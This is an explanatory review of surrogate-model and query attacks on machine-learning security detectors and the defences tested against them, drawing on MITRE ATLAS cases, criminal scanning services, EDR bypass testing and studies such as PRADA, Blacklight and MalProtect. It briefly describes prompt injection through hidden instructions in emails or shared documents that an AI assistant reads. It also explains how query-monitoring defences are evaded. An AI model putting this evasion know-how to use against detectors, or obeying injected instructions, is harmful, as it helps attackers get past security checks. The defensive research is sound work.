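ATLAS is useful for finding these cases, but its summaries can make them look more alike than they are. Its entry on Kaspersky says the researchers tested disguised malware against the "target antimalware solution", while Kaspersky's own article describes a test on a similar network. ATLAS's dates also need checking, since it places the Cylance bypass on 7 September 2019, more than seven weeks after Skylight Cyber published it.

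Some of the variation comes from how MITRE gathers its material. Yee Wei Law, of the University of South Australia, describes ATLAS as a mixture of real-world observations, demonstrations by security teams and academic research. Companies can also submit their own findings. Trend Micro, a security company, says the case it contributed about AI models in exposed online storage is based on a "real-world" attack, but MITRE classifies it as an Exercise.

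MITRE's "Demonstrated" rating for surrogate models also covers more than attacks on detectors. One case it lists under training a stand-in on similar material is the 2019 recreation of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by researchers at Brown University, who had no target to evade. In a case closer to an attack on a detector, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained copies of online translation services on the services' own output. They then used the copies to develop inputs that caused errors on the live websites of Google Translate and Systran. MITRE's own team used a stand-in trained on public data to design a printed pattern that fooled a commercial face identification service.

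These two cases are better evidence of transfer to a live service than either Palo Alto Networks test. They are less informative about malware or spam, because a mistranslated sentence does not have to get past any other layer of protection.

The detector exercises from ATLAS in the table date from 2019 to 2021. Many of the cases MITRE added in 2025 concern chatbots and AI agents. In several, researchers hid instructions in an email or a shared document and waited for an AI assistant to read it, an attack that requires no copy of the assistant's model.

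## What real attackers have been seen to do

Court records, seized websites and files from computers used in an extortion attempt show criminals testing malicious software on real security products before or during attacks. None of this evidence shows a criminal or a state training a surrogate model of a detector. That matches MITRE's July 2026 rating of the technique as Demonstrated but not Realized.

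### Scanning services for criminals

From at least 2009 until 2016, a service called Scan4you sold malware authors a way to test which antivirus products would detect a new file. Legitimate scanning services share what they receive with antivirus companies, so testing there would reveal the new file to those companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, customers paid a fee and uploaded files anonymously, and the operator promised that antivirus companies would learn nothing about the files.

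Scan4you had at least thousands of users. One of them tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. Another user relied on Scan4you to develop Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers. Citadel's developer connected the toolkit directly to Scan4you, so Citadel's users could test their malware without visiting the site.

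In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized a similar service, AVCheck. The seizure was part of Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against cybercriminal groups (The Record, *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*). AVCheck let customers check files and web domains against many security tools without alerting the vendors (TechRadar, *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*). The authorities also seized the domains of related services that sold "crypting", which the U.S. Department of Justice defines as using software to make malware difficult for antivirus programs to detect (*Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*).

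Crypting and scanning let a criminal disguise a file, see which products still detect it and disguise it again. This is in effect a query attack on many products at once, except that the vendors never see the queries. The criminal gets real verdicts without knowing any machine learning, and so has little reason to build a surrogate model.

The customers take a different risk. Police obtained AVCheck's user database, which held usernames, email addresses and payment details, according to TechNadu's *Operation Endgame*. Such a database can show who paid for tests, but it may not show what they did with the results, including whether they used them to train a surrogate.

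### Real products on private machines

Scanning services are less useful against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which companies use to monitor what programs do on their computers. AVCheck advertised itself as a "scantime" checker, which suggests that it tested files without running them. A criminal needs a working copy of an EDR product to find out how it reacts to a running attack.

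Vendors try not to sell to criminals, so a market has developed for access to their products. *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked* (Uren, 2025) describes a report by the security company SentinelOne, which found criminals buying, selling and renting access to enterprise security tools on well-known forums. Some sellers offer "semi-private" testing, with a firewall that stops the product from sending what it detects to the vendor. According to SecurityWeek's summary of SentinelOne's account, criminals also use stolen passwords or offer insiders money, in some cases more than $20,000, and a group called Nitrogen impersonated real companies to obtain licences.

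Both articles rely on SentinelOne, which Uren notes sponsors the newsletter, but a separate case supports the general picture. Unit 42, the incident-response team at Palo Alto Networks, investigated an extortion attempt in which the attackers had bought access to a client's network. The attackers had also installed Palo Alto's EDR product, Cortex XDR, on their own machines to test a tool for bypassing it. Those machines were connected to the client's network, so the investigators could examine them.

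The investigators found copies of the tool, along with videos of it being used against several vendors' products. Someone was selling it by subscription on criminal forums. The attackers failed to get past Cortex XDR, and files on one machine helped Unit 42 identify a person it believes was involved in selling the tool. Thomas, Cruz and Dinh (2025), in *TA Phone Home*, say the attackers were testing on an old version of the product. So even a rehearsal on the real product may use a different version from the one the victim is running.

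This tool tried to disable the product's monitoring rather than disguise malware as something harmless, so a surrogate that predicts "malicious" or "benign" would not have helped to develop it. Uren says criminals also sometimes use stolen passwords to log in to a victim's security tools and change the settings, and a surrogate would not help with that either. Surrogates are therefore no help with some of the rehearsal that investigators have seen.

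### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) made the main attempt to find out whether real attackers use the methods studied in laboratories. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients or the kind of altered input that researchers develop with them.

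Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its deep learning phishing detector, which was in use at the time. In July 2022 the detector had been uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to review. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked more closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

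Two researchers had tried to work out how each of 100 of these pages might have avoided detection, and *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces their results. The most common explanations were changes that anyone with an image editor could make: an altered style for the company's name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20).

The study by Apruzzese and colleagues is good evidence that simple tricks can cause problems for a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that phishers do not use surrogates. Its samples came from pages close to the detector's boundary between phishing and harmless. Attackers who followed the usual advice for surrogate attacks would push their pages well past that boundary, where the detector would confidently classify them as harmless, so the sample would miss the most successful disguises.

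It is also unclear how many of the 9,000 pages were successful evasions. Yuan and colleagues call them false negatives, phishing pages that the detector failed to flag, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues say that the detector was uncertain about them and people reviewed them. A phisher may also have blurred a logo to fool a detector or just had a poor copy of it, and Yuan and colleagues point out that only the phisher could know which.

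Simple tricks for evading a detector can make phishing pages easier for people to recognise. Yuan and colleagues showed web pages to 470 people, half of whom saw ordinary phishing pages and half of whom saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Participants recognised the real evasive pages more easily than the ordinary ones. Of four kinds of disguise made in the laboratory, three deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did, but pages with added typing errors were recognised more often. Phishers might therefore benefit from a method that found less visible changes, although participants knew they were looking for phishing and were probably more careful than usual.

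### Whether cheaper methods are enough

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that researchers measure cost badly. They reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

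In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Saving queries is one of the main reasons to use a surrogate, but a team could win this contest without one. A criminal might well prefer the faster method, especially if nobody is counting queries.

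The poster for the study, also by Apruzzese and colleagues, quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. Berlin thinks the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no shared mark that a defender could recognise, rather than calculating a disguise. A surrogate helps with calculating the disguise but may not help with building the tool.

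Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The result depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not learn why an attempt failed. A spammer who built a surrogate of only the deep-learning model would still have to get past most of the system.

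*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to network intrusion detectors. It argues that attackers cannot see a deployed detector's gradients, that outsiders cannot query such detectors, and that simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical. However, an attacker without gradients or query access could still train a surrogate on similar data. The argument for simple changes is stronger, because random changes often did fairly well in the laboratory.

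Nasr and colleagues accept that very few real attackers are known to have used gradients to harm a working system, and that an easier method usually exists. They present Gmail as an exception. Hiding malware from a specialised scanner normally takes laborious changes to the malware, but an attacker could instead fool Gmail's file-type classifier, because an identical copy of the classifier could be downloaded.

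Their example shows that calculating gradients can be the easier method when an exact copy is freely available. It is less relevant to an attacker who first has to build a surrogate. The researchers were also demonstrating an attack of their own rather than reporting a criminal's.

Nasr and colleagues also think it realistic to treat writing malware and calculating disguises as separate jobs, because they take different skills. Criminals already divide their work this way, buying network access, crypting and bypass tools from one another. If one specialist built a good surrogate-based tool, many customers could use it without understanding how it worked. The cost would be spread over all of them, which weakens the argument from cost.

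### Practitioners and the threat reports of 2026

People who run machine-learning systems have generally not seen these attacks as a pressing problem. Apruzzese and colleagues began their study after a research seminar in July 2022 that opened with the results of a survey of practitioners. The survey is titled *Why do so?*, which is how practitioners replied when asked whether they secured their models. Several seminar participants from industry said that real attackers guess.

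This evidence reflects priorities and doesn't measure how often attacks occur. Yuan and colleagues note that the interview studies in this field rely on participants' own understanding of attacks on machine learning and mainly measure awareness. Practitioners can also report only the attacks they noticed. They might never have known that a disguised file got past their detector, let alone how its author prepared it.

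The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had increased noticeably since September. The attackers used autonomous tools designed to test an organisation's security. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools that look for systems exposed to the internet and then try lists of weak passwords. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), the attackers combined these tools with cheap open AI models or with access from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that they exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster and more persistently. Neither article mentions attackers imitating a detector.

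The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 supports the view that simpler methods are often enough. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a weakness in a remote service (figures from ITPro, *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, 2026). Someone who logs in with a real password has no malicious file to disguise at that stage. But the figure covers only how attackers got in, and they may still have had to evade a detector afterwards.

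Lack of skill probably does not explain why the more capable groups have not been seen using surrogates. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has observed Russian attackers adapting and retraining open AI models for intelligence work. Anyone who can do that could probably train a classifier on a public malware collection. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC also expected most threat groups to use or repurpose existing AI models, and thought that capable open models would make it easier to build narrow tools for attack and defence. Training and attacking a surrogate may therefore take less work than it did when Apruzzese and colleagues collected their evidence, although AI makes many of the simpler methods easier too.

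### The attacker's options compared

An attacker can now choose among several ways to rehearse, and each has a different weakness.

| Method | Cost | Likeness to the target | What the vendor can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on public data | Skill and computing time; the data are free | Can agree on most ordinary files, but disguises transfer unevenly | Nothing |
| Surrogate trained on the target's answers | The same, plus thousands to millions of queries | Often closer, but may miss the reasons for a verdict | The queries, unless the product runs offline |
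| Private copy of the product | A licence, rent or a bribe | The real product, perhaps an old version or without online checks | Nothing if isolated, possibly a great deal if connected |
| Criminal scanning service | A fee | Real products, probably without monitoring of running programs | Nothing, but police may seize customer records |
| Direct queries to the live target | Little per attempt | Exact | Every attempt |

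An ordinary malware author has little reason to use anything but the scanning service, which costs little, tests many products at once and returns their actual verdicts. Building a surrogate of one product takes more work, and the AVHunter study showed that even a surrogate that agrees closely with the product can be a poor guide to what will evade it.

An attacker who tests on a private copy of a security product has to disconnect it to keep the vendor from seeing the test, but this may also cut off the checks that run on the vendor's servers. Some of the products that Rigaki and Garcia tested detected much more malware online, so a criminal who rehearsed on an offline copy could be badly misled. Surrogates often share this weakness, since one trained on the offline copy's verdicts would have the same gap. The extortionists in the Unit 42 case had the opposite problem, because their machines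 were connected and the investigators could look inside them.

Surrogates are more attractive when nobody can buy or rent the target system, as with a mail provider's filter or a bank's fraud detector. The attacker must either test on the live system, where the operator can see every attempt, or practise on an imitation. These systems also give the least feedback, and data on bank fraud are hard to get. The police cases concern tests against antivirus and other security products that criminals can obtain, so they are a poor guide to attacks on systems that criminals cannot obtain.

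### Why an absence of reports proves little

Rehearsing on a surrogate trained on public data leaves no trace with the vendor, so investigators would normally have to find the surrogate, the software used to train it, or messages about it. Apruzzese and colleagues say on their poster that attackers may be computing gradients after all, but that nobody can prove it yet.

How much we can infer from the lack of reported cases depends on how many attackers' computers investigators have examined. Suppose one skilled group in 20 uses surrogates, and investigators would always recognise one if they saw it. If they examined the computers of ten skilled groups chosen at random, the chance of finding no surrogates would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With 50 groups, it would be about 8%. In practice, investigators may see only some of the files, as Unit 42 did, and may not recognise a small trained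 classifier among them.

Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on recognising such attacks from the altered inputs themselves. Alatawi's experiment with network traffic offers some hope. A classifier could nearly always identify which method had altered a record, but it had been trained on examples of every method. Nobody has a collection of altered inputs that criminals are known to have developed on surrogates, so a defender would have to train on laboratory attacks and hope that real ones leave similar traces.

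## Tests of defences that make a detector harder to copy

An attacker who trains a surrogate on a detector's outputs depends on the operator to supply them. Operators can make the outputs less informative, falsify some, limit how many they provide, watch for people collecting them, or change the detector so that old outputs go out of date. These defences don't hinder an attacker who uses only public classifiers, which worked about as well for Rigaki and Garcia as copies of the antivirus products did.

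There is also no agreed set of countermeasures. MITRE D3FEND, a catalogue that uses digital objects to match attacks with defences, defines the technique in its entry *Extract AI Model* but does not yet link it to any of those objects.

### Verdicts without scores

The simplest defence is to return a verdict without a score. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 times as many queries to copy two-class logistic models from verdicts alone as from scores. Proofpoint says that removing its spam scores from email headers does not affect detection, so the operator may lose little by withholding them.

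*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measured how much a model's scores help someone copy and attack it. The team copied classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs, with and without the scores. The scores made almost no difference to how often the copy agreed with the target, but attacks developed on the copy transferred better with them in every setup. An operator who measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the scores were harmless.

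Keeping the model's design secret may also help. Juuti and colleagues paired target and surrogate models with one to five layers each. In 19 of the 20 pairs whose layer counts differed, attacks transferred less well than when the counts matched. The drop ranged from less than 1% to about 85%.

However, antivirus products already tend to give only verdicts, and AVHunter's surrogates still matched them closely.

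### Altered answers and watermarks

An operator can keep publishing scores but distort them. Many schemes leave the top answer unchanged so that customers still get the right verdict. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that these schemes give almost no protection against an attacker who ignores the scores and trains on the verdicts. According to *ADS-C* (2026), attackers can also learn to reverse a distortion that follows a fixed rule.

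If a scanner returns only "malicious" or "benign", a defence that falsifies its output can only change the verdict. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested such a defence on models that classify items by their connections to one another. The defence gave a wrong verdict 10% of the time. The paper concludes that its method of copying models is hard to stop even with a defence that makes the model noticeably less accurate.

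*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) helps explain why random errors achieve so little. It proves that, for classifiers with two verdicts, an attacker can overcome the errors by increasing the number of queries by only a logarithmic factor. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers about the same file is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The operator could prevent this by repeating the same wrong answer each time a file is submitted, but then a customer could never get the right answer about that file.

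Customers would not accept so many errors anyway. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a more selective scheme that falsifies answers only for inputs near the boundary between verdicts, but those are also the inputs for which an honest customer most needs a correct answer.

Operators of language models can alter answers in more ways, because they can reword a whole response. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested three ways of doing this against three extraction methods. In one of the nine combinations, the copy's average accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points. In the other eight, it either rose (two cases) or fell by at most 1.1 points.

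Watermarks hide a pattern in a detector's answers that a copy should pick up in training, so that the owner can later show where the copy came from. *ADS-C* notes that this does not prevent copying. The owner also needs access to the suspected copy, but an attacker who only rehearses on a surrogate never has to show it to anyone.

Even when a copy is found, the evidence of copying may be weak. Liu and colleagues tested three watermarks and found that the signal often did not survive training. They also tested a method that compares a suspect model's answers with the original's, but it ranked a real copy above an unrelated model in only two of 12 comparisons.

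### Limits and prices

If an operator allowed each account 100 queries a day, an attacker with one account would need 40 days to collect 4,000 answers, the number Rigaki and Garcia collected for each antivirus product. With 20 accounts, it would take two days. The limit is much more effective against larger attacks. AVHunter needed about eight million queries per product to learn the reasons for detections, which would take 11 years with 20 accounts. Finishing in a week would take more than 11,000 accounts.

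A limit therefore works better when accounts are hard to get and the operator can set it low. A company's mail server may check thousands of attachments a day, so large customers would need much higher limits. An attacker could pose as one of them, as the Nitrogen group posed as real companies.

An operator can also charge money for each query or make each query take more computing time. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making the client's computer do extra calculations to get an answer, while leaving the answer unchanged. If these took one second per query, 4,000 queries would take an attacker 67 minutes. A customer checking a million files a day would need almost 12 days of computing for each day's files. Requiring the same work for every query would burden large customers far more than attackers, so the operator has to require more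 work from suspicious clients, and must first identify them.

### Recognising extraction from the queries

Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA to detect attempts to copy a model. For each new input, it measures the distance to the most similar earlier input from the same client that received the same verdict. The researchers expected an honest client's distances to roughly follow a bell curve. Extraction methods at the time created many of their inputs by altering earlier ones in a regular way, so some distances would occur far too often to fit the curve. Once PRADA has about 100 distances, it tests them statistically and raises an alarm if they depart too far from the curve.

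Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on four extraction methods. On the digit classifier, it detected two of them after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms. A third method began with thousands of random images, and PRADA took 5,560 queries to detect it. On the traffic-sign classifier, one method escaped detection until they tightened the threshold. PRADA then detected it after 440 queries, but also raised many false alarms when the simulated client was a car that kept photographing the same sign as it approached.

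PRADA, the detector built by Juuti and colleagues, raised most of its alarms soon after the attacker switched from ordinary pictures to artificial ones. Juuti and colleagues had assumed that attackers have few real inputs and must generate the rest. That assumption fits malware poorly, since the AVHunter researchers had plenty of real programs. *D-ADD* reports that PRADA is not sensitive enough to detect copying with ordinary pictures from unrelated collections.

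Juuti and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who knew exactly how PRADA worked would need at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one to avoid detection. With ten extra queries each, 4,000 useful queries become 44,000, which would take 22 days to send from 20 accounts limited to 100 queries a day each. But PRADA examines each client separately, so an attacker with enough accounts can avoid it without the extra queries.

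In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested PRADA and two newer methods, SEAT and MMD, on queries to language models. They split each attack's 1,000 queries into 20 batches.

| Source of the attacker's questions | PRADA | SEAT | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed collection, mostly real users' requests | 1 of 20 batches flagged | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Templates and follow-up questions | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

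The newer methods always detected artificial queries but almost never detected ordinary ones. PRADA did badly on both, but the test put it at a disadvantage because each batch contained only 50 queries and its designers wanted at least 100. It also flagged one of the four harmless batches, but four batches are too few to estimate a false alarm rate reliably.

### Defences that remember queries

Other defences compare each new query with earlier ones, often from all clients, so that opening more accounts does not help an attacker. Their designers mainly wanted to stop query attacks, but an attacker with a surrogate may also send the target several versions of a file to check whether a disguise works.

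Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) built Blacklight, a defence of this kind for image classifiers. It reduces each picture to a small set of numbers, called a fingerprint, and treats a query as part of an attack if enough of its fingerprint matches an earlier one. They tested it on five kinds of query attack, which typically needed thousands of queries. Blacklight usually detected them after two to six queries, although one kind took up to 40 on average. When it rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded, whereas 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against an older defence, Stateful Detection.

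These results did not hold against attackers who adapted to the defence. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, a similar defence. The paper's own method, which examines how a whole series of queries is related, reduced the success rate to 4.08% and wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless queries. But researchers had developed the attack against the older defences, so one designed for the new method might do better.

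Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, also got past Blacklight. Their replacement first looks for similar queries, then checks whether the model's scores for them are related over time, as they would be if each query depended on the last answer. It detected up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier defence. At a 6% rate, it would still wrongly flag 6,000 of every 100,000 honest clients.

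Defences that look for similar queries tend to raise more false alarms as they detect more attacks. To catch attackers whose queries are less alike, a defender has to flag looser resemblances, which means flagging more honest queries too. Honest clients of a malware scanner may well send similar files, for example when a software company checks each new version of its program. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rates that these defences can reach.

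In the main test on malware, Rashid and Such (2023) simulated attackers who kept altering malware until a remotely hosted detector classified it as harmless. Their defence, MalProtect, checks how close each query is to earlier ones and how many features they share. It also checks whether the file has unusually many features and how much it differs overall from normal files. A small model combines these results to predict whether an attack is under way. If it predicts one, MalProtect returns the verdict "malicious", so the attacker may not notice the defence.

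The table gives evasion rates averaged across six underlying detectors for an attacker who had the detectors' training data. The rates without a defence are peak values.

| Defence | Android apps, AndroZoo | Windows programs, SLEIPNIR | Android apps, Drebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 94% | 91% |
| Similarity check only | 57.5% | 43.8% | 71.3% |
| PRADA | 46.9% | 19.3% | 62% |
| Stateful Detection | 37.5% | 50.3% | 69.9% |
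| MalProtect | 13% | 5% | 6% |

MalProtect detected attacks after two to seven queries and raised few false alarms. PRADA's 19.3% overstates how well it worked, because it also flagged a large share of harmless files. MalProtect relied most on how much a file differed from normal ones and less on the similarity between queries, which the older defences relied on.

Rashid and Such altered only feature lists. In their tests, an attacker who knew everything about MalProtect did not do significantly better. In some runs, knowing about the defence made the attack less successful, so a better-designed attack may exist. MalProtect's record held only the latest 10,000 queries, and searching it took up to 0.6 seconds. A service that receives a million files a day would fill that record in about 14 minutes, and a longer record would take proportionally longer to search.

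Rashid and Such did not test whether MalProtect can detect someone copying the detector. They argue that ordinary query limits make copying less practical, but they also assume that attackers control many accounts, which weakens any limit per account. There is no obvious reason why MalProtect would detect copying, since the queries used to train a surrogate can be thousands of unrelated, ordinary files. It might detect AVHunter, which submitted dozens of versions of each malicious file, but nobody has tested this kind of defence against AVHunter.

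### A theoretical limit

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, studied the limits of defences that only observe queries. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) cites this work for the conclusion that no efficient defence can stop some extraction attacks by analysing only the distribution of the queries. These attacks use covert learning, in which the attacker learns an unknown function through queries that reveal nothing useful about it to an onlooker with realistic computing power. As with encryption, an onlooker with unlimited computing power might still learn something from them.

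The conclusion rules out a general guarantee that monitoring queries will expose every extraction attack. It assumes that the defence sees only the queries, not other evidence such as who paid for the accounts, and must run in a reasonable time. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it applies only to models that someone can learn covertly. It therefore does not show that anyone could copy a commercial malware scanner unnoticed, especially as each query would have to be a real file.

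If an attacker submits the same mix of files as an honest customer, the queries cannot reveal the attack. However, the attacker learns less from each answer, as Rigaki and Garcia found when they chose files at random.

*MISLEADER* (2025) replaces the deployed model with one designed to stay accurate for customers while making copies trained on its outputs perform poorly. This defence does not assume that an attacker's queries look unusual. It has limited scope when a detector returns only verdicts, because a correct verdict is as useful for training a surrogate as it is to a customer.

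### Detectors on the customer's machine

Query limits and monitoring work only if the operator sees the queries. An attacker who installs an antivirus product can disconnect the computer from the internet and scan as many files as it can handle. Yang and colleagues report that AVHunter's tests took an average of 1.91 seconds per malicious file. At that speed, testing all the researchers' malware on one product takes less than three days, compared with 11 years for 20 accounts with a limit of 100 queries a day.

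Juuti and colleagues suggest that a vendor could use special hardware to isolate the model on the customer's device, so that even the device's owner could only submit queries. A defence such as PRADA could then run beside the model and block suspicious queries. The researchers did not test this arrangement. It would be hard to use in an antivirus product, because blocking queries would leave the computer unprotected, and an attacker could reinstall the product on another machine.

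The vendor could instead run the whole detector on its own servers, so that the vendor would see every query. Customers would then have to send the vendor their files, including private documents. Some products upload only a file's features, which exposes less private data. Uploading whole files is also slow. A 100-megabyte file takes 40 seconds at 20 megabits per second, and the customer also has to wait for the analysis.

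The most serious drawback is that a computer without a connection would have no protection. Most customers would probably prefer a product that runs some checks on the machine and others on the vendor's servers. An attacker can copy the local checks in private but has to send the vendor some queries to learn about the rest. Two of the four products that Rigaki and Garcia tested already detected far more malware when connected.

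### Changing the detector

A vendor can also try to change its detector faster than an attacker can copy it. But even updates as frequent as Proofpoint's outdate a surrogate only if they change verdicts that matter to the attacker, and many add new checks without removing old ones.

An attacker who took 40 days to collect 4,000 answers would lose about half a percentage point of agreement if the surrogate aged as fast as AVHunter's did, although verdicts on new malware may change faster. Yang and colleagues also inserted the malware parts AVHunter had identified into harmless programs. The products flagged 91% of these programs at first and 84% seven months later, so most of the original checks were still in place.

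Yang and colleagues suggest updating signatures more often but did not test how frequent the updates would need to be. Vendors also have to check each new signature against harmless files or risk more false alarms.

They make two other proposals, also untested. One is for the product to look for signs of probing before it scans a file, and to give misleading or inconsistent answers if it finds any. Unlike limits on accounts, this could work on a customer's machine, but a damaged file from an honest customer might trigger it.

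The other proposal is to write several independent sets of detection patterns and have the product choose among them at random. A disguise that defeated one set might then fail on computers using another, making it harder to infect many victims with the same file. But each set would have to catch malware by itself, so the vendor would have to write and maintain several patterns for each threat.

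## Tests of defences that stop attacks carrying over

Hiding a detector's answers does little against an attacker who rehearses on a public classifier. The defender also needs a detector that still catches files disguised with the help of a good surrogate. According to the theory of transfer, disguises carry over well when the target is sensitive to small changes and its gradient resembles the surrogate's. Training a detector on disguised files should make it less sensitive, and combining or rotating several models should make it a poorer match for any one surrogate. A more drastic defence is to design the detector so that the changes an attacker can make never lower a file's score.

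### Training on disguised malware

Adversarial training protected McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors mainly against the kinds of addition used in training. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) got more encouraging results with Windows programs in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*. Their main detector was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The three attacks they used replaced instructions with equivalent ones, moved pieces of code or appended data, and were meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. The attacker knew the detector's parameters, which is equivalent to having a perfect surrogate.

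Half of each training batch consisted of ordinary programs, and the other half of programs that the researchers had just altered to fool the current version of the detector. The table gives the success rate of each attack on 100 malicious programs, and the share of unmodified malware detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Detector | Instructions replaced | Code moved | Data appended | Unmodified malware detected |
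|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26% | 90% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Trained on moved code (average of several versions) | 15% | 14% | 65% | 94.8% |
| Trained on all three attacks | 13% | 14% | 21% | 91.2% |

Training on all three attacks raised the share of ordinary malware that the detector missed from 3.9% to 8.8%. If these rates held for all malware and every disguise used the code-moving attack, the hardened detector would still miss less malware overall once about one malicious program in 15 was disguised. Attackers with imperfect surrogates would get less past the original detector, so disguises would have to be more common than that for the training to reduce the total missed.

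The alterations used in training had to be aimed at the detector. When Lucas and colleagues trained it on randomly moved code instead, the code-moving attack still succeeded 78% of the time. Training with the largest amounts of appended data reduced detection of unmodified malware to 17% and made the attacks more successful.

The training gave only partial protection against unfamiliar changes. The detector trained on all three attacks caught 49% of the malware altered with a separate set of modifications, while the original detector caught 23%.

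Producing the altered programs was also slow. Lucas and colleagues used more than 140 parallel workers on 13 servers, and one pass through the training data still took one to ten days. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) dropped the requirement that altered training files still run. Its method changes the bytes most likely to mislead the detector, even if this breaks the program. This cut computation by 91% on average and reduced the strongest attack's success rate from as much as 100% to less than 20%. The detectors still caught more than 95% of unmodified malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which eliminated most of the earlier loss in detection.

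Defenders need working samples of disguised malware to test a defence. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that adding correctly labelled samples of this kind to the training data lowered evasion rates, but that the tools for generating the samples were hard to run reliably.

### Training against public models

A defender who expects attackers to use public models can train against those models. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on image classifiers in *PubDef*. They collected 24 public models and 11 attack methods, making 264 combinations. They trained their own model on pictures altered with a single attack method to fool only three or four of the public models. They then measured its accuracy against the most damaging of the 264 combinations.

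The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures, then accuracy under the worst attack. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs, and ImageNet is a larger, more varied collection.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3%, then 0% | 80.4%, then 0% |
| Best ordinary adversarial training | 85.3%, then 68.8% | 63.0%, then 36.2% |
| Diverse ensemble with adversarial training (TRS) | 86.9%, then 66.7% | Not tested |
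| PubDef | 96.1%, then 88.6% | 78.6%, then 63.0% |

PubDef lost little accuracy because it defended against a narrower threat. It also worked well against combinations missing from its training, with accuracy at most 7.6 percentage points lower than against those it had trained on, so attacks developed on different public models apparently have a lot in common. Combining four public models into one surrogate did not help the attacker.

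An attacker with the model's own parameters could still reduce its accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues also assumed that attackers lacked the data or expertise to train surrogates, though they acknowledge that a determined attacker might train one and bypass the defence. This is a serious limitation for malware detection, because EMBER2024 supplies features and labels for millions of files.

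### Hardened models as surrogates

Attackers can also use a model hardened by adversarial training as their surrogate. Three recent studies examined this, but all used images, so their figures may not apply to malware. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found that most defences borrowed from image classification did not work well on malware, though adversarial training was an exception.

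*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary and hardened versions of the same networks. Hardened targets classified 48.09% of altered pictures correctly when the surrogate was an ordinary model, but only 13.16% when the surrogate was also hardened. The researchers say this is because hardened models rely more on the main parts of an object, such as a bird's head and legs, and less on fine texture. Other models also rely on those main parts, so an attack aimed at those parts carries over.

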